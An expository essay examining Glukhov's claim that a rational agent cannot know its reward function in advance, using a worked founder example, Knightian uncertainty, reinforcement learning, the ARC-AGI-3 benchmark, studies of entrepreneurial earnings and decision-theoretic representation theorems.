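# Can a Rational Agent Know Its Reward Function in Advance Under Deep Uncertainty?

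## The argument and the terms it uses

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often describe a person, an animal or a machine as an agent that maximises reward. The agent has some measure of how well things are going, and it acts to make that measure as high as possible. To choose the action that brings the most reward, an agent seems to need to know in advance what each action would bring. But someone who starts a company or spends ten years on an invention usually has no such information.

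*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argued that, because of this gap, reward maximisation cannot explain entrepreneurship, innovation or crime. Glukhov, who works on artificial intelligence at the bank JPMorgan Chase, wrote the preprint as a reply to a well-known hypothesis about intelligence. Most of the preprint deals with other matters, such as perception, evolution and language. The argument about advance knowledge takes up only a few paragraphs in the part on economics, and it uses "reward" for several things, so the terms need to be defined first.

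### Reward, return and expected reward

A *reward* is a number that measures how well things are going for an agent at one moment. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or outcome. A *return* is the total reward that the agent collects over a course of action. Later rewards often count for less than early ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

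r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 at the third step adds 81 to the return.

The *expected reward* of an action is the average of its possible returns, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a founder has a job offer and an idea for a company, and can pursue only one. The figures below are invented. Each return covers the whole course of action, after any discounting.

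| Choice | Outcome | Probability | Return | Probability × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | She works for the salary agreed | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Venture | The company fails | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | It survives as a small firm | 0.25 | 80 | 20 |
| Venture | It grows large | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |

The venture's expected reward is 0 + 20 + 50 = 70, against 100 for the job. A founder who trusts these figures and maximises expected reward takes the job. An outcome with a probability of one in twenty contributes 50 of the venture's 70.

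### The hypothesis under attack

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their example from nature is a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger low. To do that well in a real wood, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places and mislead rivals about them. One simple goal in a complicated environment thus requires perception, planning, memory and some social skill. The paper opposes the view that each ability needs its own goal, such as sorting images correctly for perception.

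The paper also conjectures that an artificial agent able to learn by trial and error would in practice develop general intelligence if placed in a rich enough environment. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need.

Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent", so the squirrel's behaviour may count as reward-maximising whether or not it forecasts future meals. The agent also receives reward step by step, as an observation from its environment, and need not have the reward function before it starts. Glukhov adds the requirement that a rational agent compute that function beforehand. Silver and colleagues further assume that agents have limited memory and must act in real time, as prey must when a lion attacks, so they would accept that there is much an agent cannot calculate.

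*Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal article replying to the same hypothesis, criticizes the use of a single number for reward when an agent has several objectives. Glukhov shares that criticism, but his argument about advance knowledge does not depend on it. A founder who kept separate scores for money, independence and friendship would have just as much trouble forecasting each of them.

### Glukhov's argument in four premises

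Glukhov starts with *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who pursues wealth and can judge which means will bring it, an idea he traces to John Stuart Mill. He thinks the model is useful within limits, and he draws a general argument from two cases where it fails. He writes that the typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward in relative terms, because the rest of society captures most of the gain, yet people keep innovating. Crime also persists in parts of rich societies, although lawful work would give most criminals a better lifetime income.

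1. An agent can rationally maximise reward in entrepreneurship, innovation or crime only if it can compute the reward function beforehand, from the state of its environment, its constraints and its preferences, and on a time scale that fits the decision.
2. Outside rare and trivial situations the agent cannot do this, because the uncertainties in these activities are often difficult or impossible to quantify or even to specify.
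3. Learning the function from experience does not fill the gap, because the agent would have to repeat the activity many times and a lifetime offers too few chances.
4. People therefore have to rely on robust heuristics (rules of thumb that work tolerably well across many situations), norms, customs and habits.

Premise 1 includes a clause about time, so even a fully specified problem could fail Glukhov's test if the calculations took too long. If the employer wants a reply by Friday, for example, the founder can't use an answer that would take her five years of study to reach.

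He holds premise 3 less firmly than the others. He accepts that someone who makes small and frequent innovations, runs a subsistence business or commits petty crimes may gather a moderate number of cases over a lifetime. But he doubts that even this many would let the person reliably estimate the rare extreme results or tell skill from luck. The founder is in a worse position than any of these people, because she can try perhaps five times if each company takes six or seven years to succeed or fail.

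Glukhov offers little support for premise 2 beyond calling it almost self-evident, and he gives no figures for the earnings of innovators or criminals. His cases are also in some tension with his general argument. The cases rest on the claim that people choose *against* their expected reward, which assumes that somebody can estimate it, while the general argument is that the agent cannot. Both can hold if the first claim is about averages that a researcher works out afterwards for a whole group, and the second is about one person deciding in advance about her own case. But then the observation that founders do badly on average is weak evidence about whether a particular founder is making a mistake.

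Glukhov also notes that these activities demand commitment, meaning that the agent sticks to a policy despite new information and the reward so far. This may well be true of many founders, but it concerns how people carry out a plan they have already chosen, and none of the four premises depends on it.

### Three things an agent might know

"Knowing the reward function" can mean having the *scoring rule*. For instance, the founder might decide to count her earnings over ten years and subtract something for every year in which she hardly sees her family. She can choose this rule without a forecast.

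It can also mean that she knows the *score of a particular outcome*. Suppose a friend asks how she would score an outcome in which a larger firm buys the company in its fourth year and requires her to stay for two more. She may know her scoring rule and still be unable to answer, because the friend hasn't told her the price. Or the rule may depend on something like contentment, which she can only judge once she is living that life.

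The phrase can also mean that she knows the *expected reward of an action*, which is 70 for the venture. To know this, she needs a list of outcomes, a score and a probability for each, and time to do the arithmetic.

An agent can have some of this knowledge without the rest. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of 0 at every step until the last, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This is the entire scoring rule, and it immediately gives the score of any finished game, but not the expected reward of an opening move, which depends on everything that may follow. Conversely, a survey might show how satisfied people are, on average, after five years in a profession. A newcomer who resembles them could use that average to estimate her expected reward without knowing what the satisfaction consists of.

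Glukhov switches between these meanings. Premise 1 includes the agent's preferences among the inputs to the computation, so the agent must be computing something else, presumably the expected reward of going into business. His discussion of learning begins with an agent that learns "the reward or loss function" (a loss is a reward with the sign reversed) and ends with one that estimates expected reward and rare extreme risks. Earlier, he says that no single reward function could capture all of an entrepreneur's motives, which is a point about the scoring rule. On crime, he writes that the inputs to the loss functions are uncertain and that the shape of the functions is unknown, which are two different problems.

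The slide in meaning makes the argument invalid if each premise is read in its most plausible sense, because the two premises then concern different things. Premise 1 is most plausible as a claim about the scoring rule, since it is hard to see how anyone could deliberately maximise something without a way to tell more of it from less. Premise 2 is most plausible as a claim about expected reward. The founder can know that she wants money and time with her family, but uncertainty about customers and competitors stops her from knowing how much of either the venture will bring.

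A charitable reader can make the argument coherent by reading "expected reward" throughout. Premise 1 then becomes the much stronger claim that an agent acts rationally as a maximiser only if it can assign a number to each of its options before it acts. Most of the dispute is about that claim.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Older work by economists provides the support that premise 2 needs. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The distinction was part of his explanation of profit. Businesses can insure against losses or allow for them in their calculations when they can measure the chances, but when they cannot, competition fails to price things accurately and some businesses make a profit.

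Knight separated three situations in which people speak of probability. With fair dice, a person can work out the chances from the set-up alone. In life insurance nobody can do that, but a company can count deaths in a large group of similar people and use the proportions. The remaining cases are *estimates*. Knight put most business decisions in this group because each differs too much from the others for a count to help.

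The founder's figures of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 seem to be the same kind as the insurer's, since someone could have got them by counting what became of earlier companies. They apply to her company only if it resembles those companies in the respects that matter, and if the idea is really new, there may be no good way to tell.

Scholars disagree about what Knight meant by uncertainty. On the familiar reading, a person facing uncertainty knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, drew on Knight's student notes, drafts and letters to argue that under "Knightian uncertainty" entrepreneurs cannot specify the set of possible outcomes at all, partly because their own actions change what is possible. They also argue that Knight thought the future was undetermined and rejected the view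 that chance is only a name for our ignorance of causes. The archival material means this reading should be taken seriously, but the reading is partly reconstruction, and Knight's own summary of the practical difference between risk and uncertainty mentions only whether people know the distribution of outcomes.

On the day the founder decides, it makes no difference to her whether the future is undetermined or only hidden from her. But the distinction affects whether more research could supply the missing numbers.

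Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar line with examples. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of uncertain matters are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. On such matters, he wrote, there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability: "We simply do not know." People must still act, so they behave as if they had added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability, a calculation associated with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. According to Keynes, they actually rely on conventions, such as copying what most others do.

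The invention is close to the founder's case, and Keynes had written about founders directly a year earlier in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He thought that in the past, optimistic people went into business as a way of life and did not really rely on a precise calculation of profit. He also thought that even afterwards nobody could tell whether the sums invested had on average earned more or less than the going rate of interest. If he was right about that, Glukhov's claim that innovators do badly on average needs better evidence than Glukhov gives.

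The two economists' remarks support premises 2 and 4, but not premise 1. Neither economist shows that acting without the calculation is irrational.

### What goes missing from the founder's table

From here on, *risk* means uncertainty in which people know or can estimate the outcomes and their probabilities. *Deep uncertainty* means uncertainty in which nobody can give well-founded numbers for the probabilities or the worth of the outcomes, or list everything that might happen. Glukhov's phrase about what agents cannot "quantify or specify" covers at least two gaps, and his remarks on motives add another. Each of these gaps removes different entries from the founder's table.

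The founder can still list failure, survival and growth, with their returns of 0, 80 and 1,000, but she no longer has their probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. She knows only that the venture will return one of those three numbers, which doesn't settle the choice because the job's 100 lies between the lowest and the highest. A rough guess at the probabilities may not settle it either. If the probability of failure is 0.67 instead of 0.70, and the probability of growth is 0.08 instead of 0.05, the venture's expected reward rises from 70 to 100, the same as the job's.

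**Missing outcomes.** In this case, whole rows are missing. A rival might claim that the product infringes a patent and leave the founder in debt, or customers might ignore the product but pay well for a tool she built to make it. If she has thought of neither outcome, she assigns them no probability or reward, a state economists call *unawareness*.

The probabilities she has listed are now doubtful too, because they add up to 1 and leave no room for other outcomes. If the unlisted outcomes have a combined probability *q* and an average return *z*, and the listed probabilities shrink in proportion, the venture's expected reward is (1 − *q*) × 70 + *q* × *z*. The founder knows neither *q* nor *z*, and she may not realise that the formula should include them.

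In a case of **missing worth**, the agent has a complete list of outcomes and sound probabilities for them, but does not know the return from one or more of them. The founder accepts that the company has a 5 per cent chance of growing large. She can describe what would happen if it did, down to the number of employees and the hours she would work, but she cannot say how good that life would be for her.

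If *x* stands for its return, the venture's expected reward is 20 + 0.05*x*, which exceeds the job's 100 only when *x* is above 1,600. A founder who cannot tell whether *x* is nearer 1,000 or 2,000 cannot rank her two options, however good her probabilities are. One source of the difficulty, Glukhov notes, is that some entrepreneurs want financial success while others care more about affiliation or self-acceptance. A founder who wants all of these has to express them in a common unit before she can fill in the column. The job's 100 may be uncertain too. The salary is in the contract, but if she has never done that kind of work, she may not know what the job would be worth to her.

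## Learning the reward by trial instead of knowing it beforehand

The most direct reply to Glukhov's first premise is that an agent can learn what its actions are worth by taking them. Agents learn this way in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science from which Silver and colleagues take their terms. The agent only has to observe the reward at each step and doesn't need to know the rule that produces it.

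Silver and colleagues treat everything outside the agent's decision-making part as environment, including the agent's own body, so hunger and contentment can be observations too. The founder can notice in her second year that she is miserable, even if she had no formula for misery a year earlier.

### How the estimate changes

A simple learning agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but now and then it tries another to learn more about it. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the result:

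new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed return − old estimate)

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the founder starts with a guess of 100 for the venture, the same as the job, and uses an α of 0.1.

| Result of the venture | Old estimate | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails (0) | 100 | 100 + 0.1 × (0 − 100) | 90 |
| It survives as a small firm (80) | 90 | 90 + 0.1 × (80 − 90) | 89 |
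| It grows large (1,000) | 89 | 89 + 0.1 × (1,000 − 89) | 180.1 |

These calculations do not use the probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, or a list of possible outcomes. If a patent claim she had never thought of left her with a return of −50, she would enter it into the formula like any other result, and her estimate would fall to about 157.

The agent can update its estimate before the final result by replacing the observed return in the formula with *r* + γ*V*, where *r* is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor, and *V* is its estimate for the situation it has reached. Suppose the founder valued starting a company at 60. She uses up savings worth 10 in the first year and reaches a position that she values at 90. With a γ of 0.9, the new figure is −10 + 81 = 71, and her estimate rises from 60 to 61.1. She has learned something after one year instead of six, but the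 90 is itself an estimate, possibly based on little experience of year-old companies.

Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-learning* (1992) that a common version of this method eventually finds the correct values. Their proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, limited rewards, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, and that the agent never stops trying every action in every situation.

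So premise 1 is not true of every agent that maximises reward. Glukhov could answer that the agent isn't maximising in its early attempts, because its first choice depends on an arbitrary starting guess. This hardly matters to an agent that will choose thousands of times, but someone who chooses only once learns the reward too late to use it. The argument therefore now depends heavily on premise 3, that a lifetime offers too few attempts.

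### Games that do not reveal their goal

In the learning method above, the agent at least receives a reward that measures how well it has done. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system must also work out what counts as success. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Its only instructions are a short prompt that includes the sentence "Your goal is to win" but doesn't explain what winning consists of.

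The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the number of actions a good human player needed to the number the system took. For example, a system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1 per cent.

The best model scored 0.50 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9 per cent in a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes later ARC Prize figures of 70.3 and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest score in the standard set-up reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) is 81.2 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

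These results show that an agent can discover a goal nobody has described to it and then pursue it efficiently. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and planned with them, a very different method from adjusting an estimate up and down. Memory of earlier attempts also matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better once it could keep its previous reasoning.

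But the games are much easier to learn than business is. *Memento 3* (2026), which presents a system that plays them, models each level as deterministic, with a fixed set of states that complete it. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so the agent can learn from one observation what the founder would need many ventures to learn. The level ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent knows it has succeeded.

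The agent also loses little by trying an action. The controls can include a key that undoes the last move, and the agent can reason and rehearse without adding to its count of actions. The official evaluation allows five times the median human number of actions on each level. An earlier preview allowed far more, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a limit of 96,000 steps for a single game. The founder has perhaps five attempts. She also has to estimate a rare payoff that depends on chance and decide how much money would make up for a missed year with her family, and no game in the test requires either of these judgments.

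### How many ventures the founder would need

If the founder learns about ventures only by starting them, she needs 14 for a better than even chance of seeing at least one grow large. Each has a 0.95 chance of not growing large, so the chance that none of *n* ventures grows large is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.513 for 13 ventures and 0.488 for 14. At six or seven years each, 14 ventures would take her 84 to 98 years. With five ventures, she has a 77 per cent chance of seeing no large success.

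Estimating the expected reward takes much longer, because the returns vary so much. Their variance is the average of the squared returns minus the square of the average return:

0.70 × 0² + 0.25 × 80² + 0.05 × 1,000² − 70² = 46,700

The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical return lies from the average, is the square root of this, or about 216. The average of *n* independent ventures has a standard deviation of 216/√*n*. About 95 per cent of the time, it falls within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the true value. The founder would like to be accurate to within 30, because that is the difference between the venture's 70 and the job's 100. This requires

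*n* ≥ (1.96 × 216 / 30)² ≈ 199

She would need about 200 ventures, or at least 1,200 years. The 95 per cent rule is only approximate for returns this lopsided, but a more exact method would still give a number far above five.

Her average after five ventures is likely to be badly wrong. If none of them grows large, it can't be above 80, and if one does, it is at least 200. It will be within 30 of the true 70 only if at least three survive as small firms and none grows large, which has about a 9 per cent chance of happening.

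Rarer successes make the problem worse. Suppose the large payoff were 10,000 instead of 1,000 and its probability were 0.005 instead of 0.05, with failure correspondingly more likely. The expected reward would still be 70, but she would need about 2,100 ventures to estimate it with the same accuracy.

Glukhov also doubts that people can separate skill from luck. If half of all founders are skilled and have a 10 per cent chance of a large success with each venture, while the others have a 5 per cent chance, five attempts give a founder little evidence of which kind she is. The probability that she is skilled rises from 50 to 64 per cent if she has at least one large success, and falls to 43 per cent if she has none.

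The result is quite different for someone who makes frequent attempts and whose returns vary little. If a baker tries a new loaf every week and the returns have a standard deviation of 20, she could estimate the average return to within 3 after 171 loaves, or a little over three years. Glukhov is therefore right to make an exception for small and frequent innovations.

These figures treat each venture as a single observation, but the founder sees orders and complaints every week, and she can test a cheap prototype before she gives up her job offer. This could save her years if early signs predict the final return well. But to learn how well they predict it, she would need to know the outcomes of many other companies with similar signs.

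### Early failures that end the search

The calculation also assumes that the founder keeps starting companies whatever happens. A learner who follows her own estimates would often stop.

A venture with a 10 per cent chance of growing large, a 25 per cent chance of surviving as a small firm and a 65 per cent chance of failing has an expected reward of 120, compared with 100 for the job. Nine founders in ten will still get 0 or 80 from their first attempt. If they treat that result as their estimate of the venture's reward, they will switch to the job and never discover their mistake, because they will learn nothing more about ventures there. The tenth founder overestimates the venture, but she starts more companies, and their results bring her estimate down.

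Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that agents who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and new options, even if they don't dislike risk or novelty. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias because one bad result has less influence, but agents also stay longer with options that really are bad.

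This weakens another of Glukhov's arguments, that reward maximisation can't explain a founder's commitment despite discouraging results. If most good ventures look bad at first, a reward maximiser may need some persistence. It doesn't follow that founders persist for this reason, or for the right length of time.

### Irreversible mistakes

The founder can at least take a job after a failed company. Other experiments leave the agent unable to try again. Someone who commits a serious crime to find out whether it is worthwhile may spend years in prison, and employers may then refuse to hire him. Even if he has learned that lawful work was better, he can no longer get the jobs he could have had before.

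*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) proves that any agent guaranteed to be *asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its prospects eventually become as good as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start and acted perfectly from the same position. Computable environments are roughly those that a computer program could simulate, including ones with chance events. An agent is incapacitated if it loses the ability to bring certain events about.

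However much evidence the agent has, there is always a possible environment in which some action it has avoided would now bring it the highest reward permanently. To keep its guarantee for that environment too, the agent has to keep trying things, including dangerous things, for as long as it can.

The result assumes that, in the actual environment, the agent isn't approaching a state where it could receive nearly the maximum reward forever. Otherwise, the agent might reach such a state and have no reason to explore further. Cohen, Catt and Hutter do not make the common reinforcement learning assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake. An agent could not meet Watkins and Dayan's requirement to keep trying every action in every situation if one of those actions were fatal.

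The theorem concerns an unlimited future and a guarantee that covers every computable environment, so it does not imply that the founder will be ruined. She can do without such a guarantee. Cohen, Catt and Hutter themselves propose an agent that explores by following a mentor and aims only to do about as well as the mentor. The founder might similarly refuse to borrow against her house, and never learn what would have happened if she had borrowed.

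To avoid fatal experiments, though, an agent must know something before it begins. Silver and colleagues accept this: a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Similarly, Glukhov says that a household robot must not discover by trial and error that killing is wrong. This requirement is much weaker than premise 1, because the agent can know which few actions to avoid without calculating the reward of all the others.

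### What inventors and founders have earned

Researchers can collect far more cases than any one founder. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, studied 1,091 inventions that independent inventors had submitted to a Canadian centre for evaluation. Only 75 reached the market. Of those, 60 per cent had negative returns, while six had returns above 1,400 per cent. An investor in all the inventions would have earned about 11.4 per cent a year, more than a risk-free investment but less than the long-run return on early-stage venture capital funds.

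These figures fit Glukhov's claim that innovation is a poor bet in relative terms, although the average return was clearly positive. Even a large sample can easily miss the successes that matter most. A random sample of 100 of the 1,091 inventions would have had a 56 per cent chance of including none of the six big winners.

In *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?*, Hamilton (2000) compared self-employed men with employees in an American household survey from the 1980s. Most of the self-employed earned less at the start, and their earnings grew more slowly afterwards. After ten years in business, the median self-employed man earned 35 per cent less than he would have earned as an employee. Hamilton found no sign that less able workers were choosing self-employment, and concluded that many people accept lower pay because they like being their own boss.

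Newer studies make the gap look smaller or reverse it for some groups. *Are Household Surveys Like Tax Forms?* (Hurst, Li and Pugsley, 2014) compared self-employed people's reported income with their spending and estimated that they under-report their income in surveys by about 25 per cent. If this applied evenly to Hamilton's figures, a reported income of 65 would really be about 87, and the gap would shrink from 35 to 13 per cent.

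Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, objected that comparing people at one moment ignores the option of going back to a job. He followed people over time and found that many attempts at self-employment end within two years and that those who return to paid work lose little by having tried. The founder's table leaves out this option because it gives a failed company a return of 0 for the whole period. If she could close a failing company early and still earn 50 from a job, the venture's expected reward would rise from 70 to 105, above the job's 100.

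In *Smart and Illicit*, Levine and Rubinstein (2017) separated people with incorporated businesses from other self-employed people. They argued that incorporation is a better sign of entrepreneurship than self-employment alone, because many self-employed people without incorporated businesses do manual or routine work. People tended to earn more after starting an incorporated business than they had as employees. So Glukhov's claim about low expected rewards may hold for some kinds of founder but not others, and it is too uncertain to support much of his argument.

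### Letting other people do the sampling

Premise 3 is about an agent that learns "on-policy", from the results of its own current way of acting. But reinforcement learning also includes "off-policy" methods, which can use other agents' results. People also learn from the results of others. Evolution, markets and written records accumulate the results of far more attempts than one person could make, and an investor who backs 200 companies can gain the founder's 1,200 years of experience within a decade.

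This reply to premise 3 is strong if the founder's venture resembles the earlier ones, but weaker if founders differ. Suppose a huge record shows an average return of exactly 70, but founders' individual expected rewards follow a bell curve around 70 with a standard deviation of 40. About 23 per cent of founders then have an expected reward above 100. A founder who knows nothing else about herself should still estimate 70 and take the job if she maximises expected reward. But the job is the wrong choice for that 23 per cent, and she can't find out whether she is one of them by adding more companies to the record.

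She can combine the record with her own results. A standard formula gives her own average the weight

40² / (40² + 46,700/*n*)

where *n* is the number of ventures she has tried and 46,700 is the variance from before. After five ventures, the weight is about 0.15. If one of the five grew large, one became a small firm and three failed, her own average would be 216. Her estimate should then be 70 + 0.15 × (216 − 70), or about 92, so even after a large success the record still favours the job.

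The founder's idea is new, but in one sense it still has a record, because Åstebro's inventions were also new when their inventors submitted them. Their results are evidence about new inventions in general. But she also has to decide which group she belongs to. The results for Hamilton's self-employed men suggest that she should expect to earn less than in a job, while those for Levine and Rubinstein's incorporated owners suggest that she should expect to earn more. She could belong to both groups, and she can't learn from either study which average to use.

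## Utility as a description of preferences, not something the agent computes

The founder learns very little from five ventures about what ventures are worth. Decision theorists have another reply to premise 1, which doesn't depend on how many attempts she gets. In the classical theory, an agent has preferences between options, and a utility function is a set of numbers that summarises them. The founder can then maximise expected utility without working out a utility, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

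### Recovering the numbers from choices

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard version of this idea in the 1940s. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, options that lead to listed outcomes with known probabilities, and made four assumptions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
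- *Transitivity*: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.

They proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the agent's order of preference. This kind of result is called a *representation theorem*.

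Suppose a theorist knows the founder's possible outcomes but not their returns. He gives failure a utility of 0 and a large company a utility of 1. He asks whether she would give up the job for tickets that offer different chances of a large company and otherwise failure. She refuses at 5 per cent, accepts at 20 per cent and is indifferent at 10 per cent, so the job has a utility of 0.10. In the same way, he finds that she is indifferent between a small firm and a ticket with an 8 per cent chance, so a small firm has a utility of 0.08.

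He can now work out how she should rank the venture. By independence, he can replace the small firm with the ticket she likes equally well. The venture is then as good as a single ticket whose chance of a large company is

0.05 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.07

She would need a 10 per cent chance to give up the job, so she prefers the job. Multiplying the utilities by 1,000 gives 0, 80, 100 and 1,000, the returns in her original table. She only had to know which of two options she preferred, not these numbers.

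The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, and any other pair of numbers in the same order would have worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that this is why utilities cannot show that one person wants something more than another person does. Utilities also include attitudes to risk. A more cautious founder might give up the job only for at least a 30 per cent chance of a large company, which would give the job a utility of 0.30.

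### Recovering the probabilities too

In these lotteries, the probabilities are given. Leonard Savage, a statistician, removed that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent chooses between *acts*, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. If her preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability for each event as well as a utility function.

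To measure the founder's probability that her company will grow large, the theorist lets her choose between two bets. She wins a holiday in one if the company grows large, and the same holiday in the other if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she is indifferent between the bets when five balls are red, her probability is 0.05. Savage's own proof uses only her preferences about which events to bet on. In place of the urn, it assumes that she can divide events finely enough to determine exact probabilities.

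Savage's axioms again include completeness and transitivity. When comparing two acts, the agent must also ignore any state in which they have the same outcome, and the size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on. An outcome must be worth the same in every state, so if a salary is worth more to her in a recession, she has to count "a salary in a recession" as a separate outcome.

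This seems to answer Knight's worry about estimates, because the founder can have a probability for her company without any similar companies to count. But the theorem only guarantees that her probabilities are consistent with her other preferences. A founder who gave her company a 50 per cent chance of growing large could satisfy every axiom and be far too confident.

The theorem also requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones, such as an act that gives the founder a large company even in a state where nobody buys her product. And she must be able to list the states, which Savage thought reasonable only in what he called small worlds.

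Still, premise 1 looks much too strong if this is what maximising means. As Buchak writes in *Decision Theory*, the agent can follow the rule even if her utility function "is opaque to her". She has to keep her preferences consistent, which she can do by comparing options two at a time.

### When a reward function can represent preferences

Utilities apply to whole outcomes, whereas rewards arrive step by step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a reward received over time. It is a claim about goals, unlike the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, which is about intelligence.

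In 2021, Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some goals don't fit. A *Markov* reward depends only on the agent's present situation and action, and not on what came before. Suppose the founder wants to work on exactly one day of each weekend and doesn't mind which. Let the situation record only what day it is, and let *a* and *a′* be the rewards for working and resting on Saturday, and *b* and *b′* those for working and resting on Sunday. Her two good plans must have the same total, *M*:

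*a* + *b′* = *a′* + *b* = *M*

The two bad plans, working both days and resting both days, have totals of *a* + *b* and *a′* + *b′*. These add up to 2*M*, so they can't both be below *M*. Whatever rewards she chooses, at least one bad plan has a total at least as high as the good plans.

Abel and colleagues also found such exceptions when they drew sets of acceptable behaviours at random in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward function could express some of the sets. Their algorithms can efficiently find a suitable reward function when one exists, and report when none does.

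Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly what preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. The agent has preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. These preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth about time. In terms of utility, the fifth is

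*u*(*t* followed by A) − *u*(*t* followed by B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]

where *t* is a first experience, A and B are possible continuations, and γ(*t*) is a discount factor that may depend on *t*. If one future is 50 better than another and γ is 0.9, putting the same year in front of both reduces the difference to 45. It can't reverse the order. The weekend plan breaks this axiom because the founder prefers to rest on Sunday if she worked on Saturday and to work on Sunday if she didn't.

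She can solve the problem by making "Sunday after a working Saturday" a separate situation. But in general, a reward defined this way might depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. This supports Glukhov on the narrow point that consistent preferences don't guarantee that an agent can calculate a reward from them at each step.

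Abel and colleagues showed that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them. Someone who writes a reward function for another agent may therefore need to know which environment the agent will face. This result seems to support him more, but its tasks are ways of behaving in a particular environment. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between histories instead, and if these satisfy the five axioms, one reward function represents them in every environment.

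In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They compare rewards to the words of a language, and argue that what rewards mean is the preferences they express between ways of acting. Different numbers can therefore express the same goal. For example, a runner training for a marathon can add a bonus for beating yesterday's time without changing which training plan is best, as long as she also adds a suitable penalty for getting slower.

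If they are right, the founder's question about how much a large company would be worth to her is a question about her preferences. The break-even value of 1,600 is 16 times the job's 100, so she can instead ask whether she would give up the job for a 1 in 16 chance of a large company, with failure otherwise.

### Acting as if one had calculated

The economist Milton Friedman defended such descriptions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) with the example of an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly. The player doesn't solve any formulas, but someone who assumed that he did would predict his shots well. Friedman thought economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether people actually do the calculations it describes.

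He also explained why the predictions tend to succeed. A player who couldn't reach roughly the right result wouldn't be an expert, and a business whose behaviour was far from profitable would probably not last. These explanations rely on practice and selection. The founder has never started a company, and so lacks the kind of practice the billiards player gained from thousands of shots. Selection may leave companies that look as if somebody had calculated well, but it happens only after their founders have decided, and companies can survive through luck as well as good judgment.

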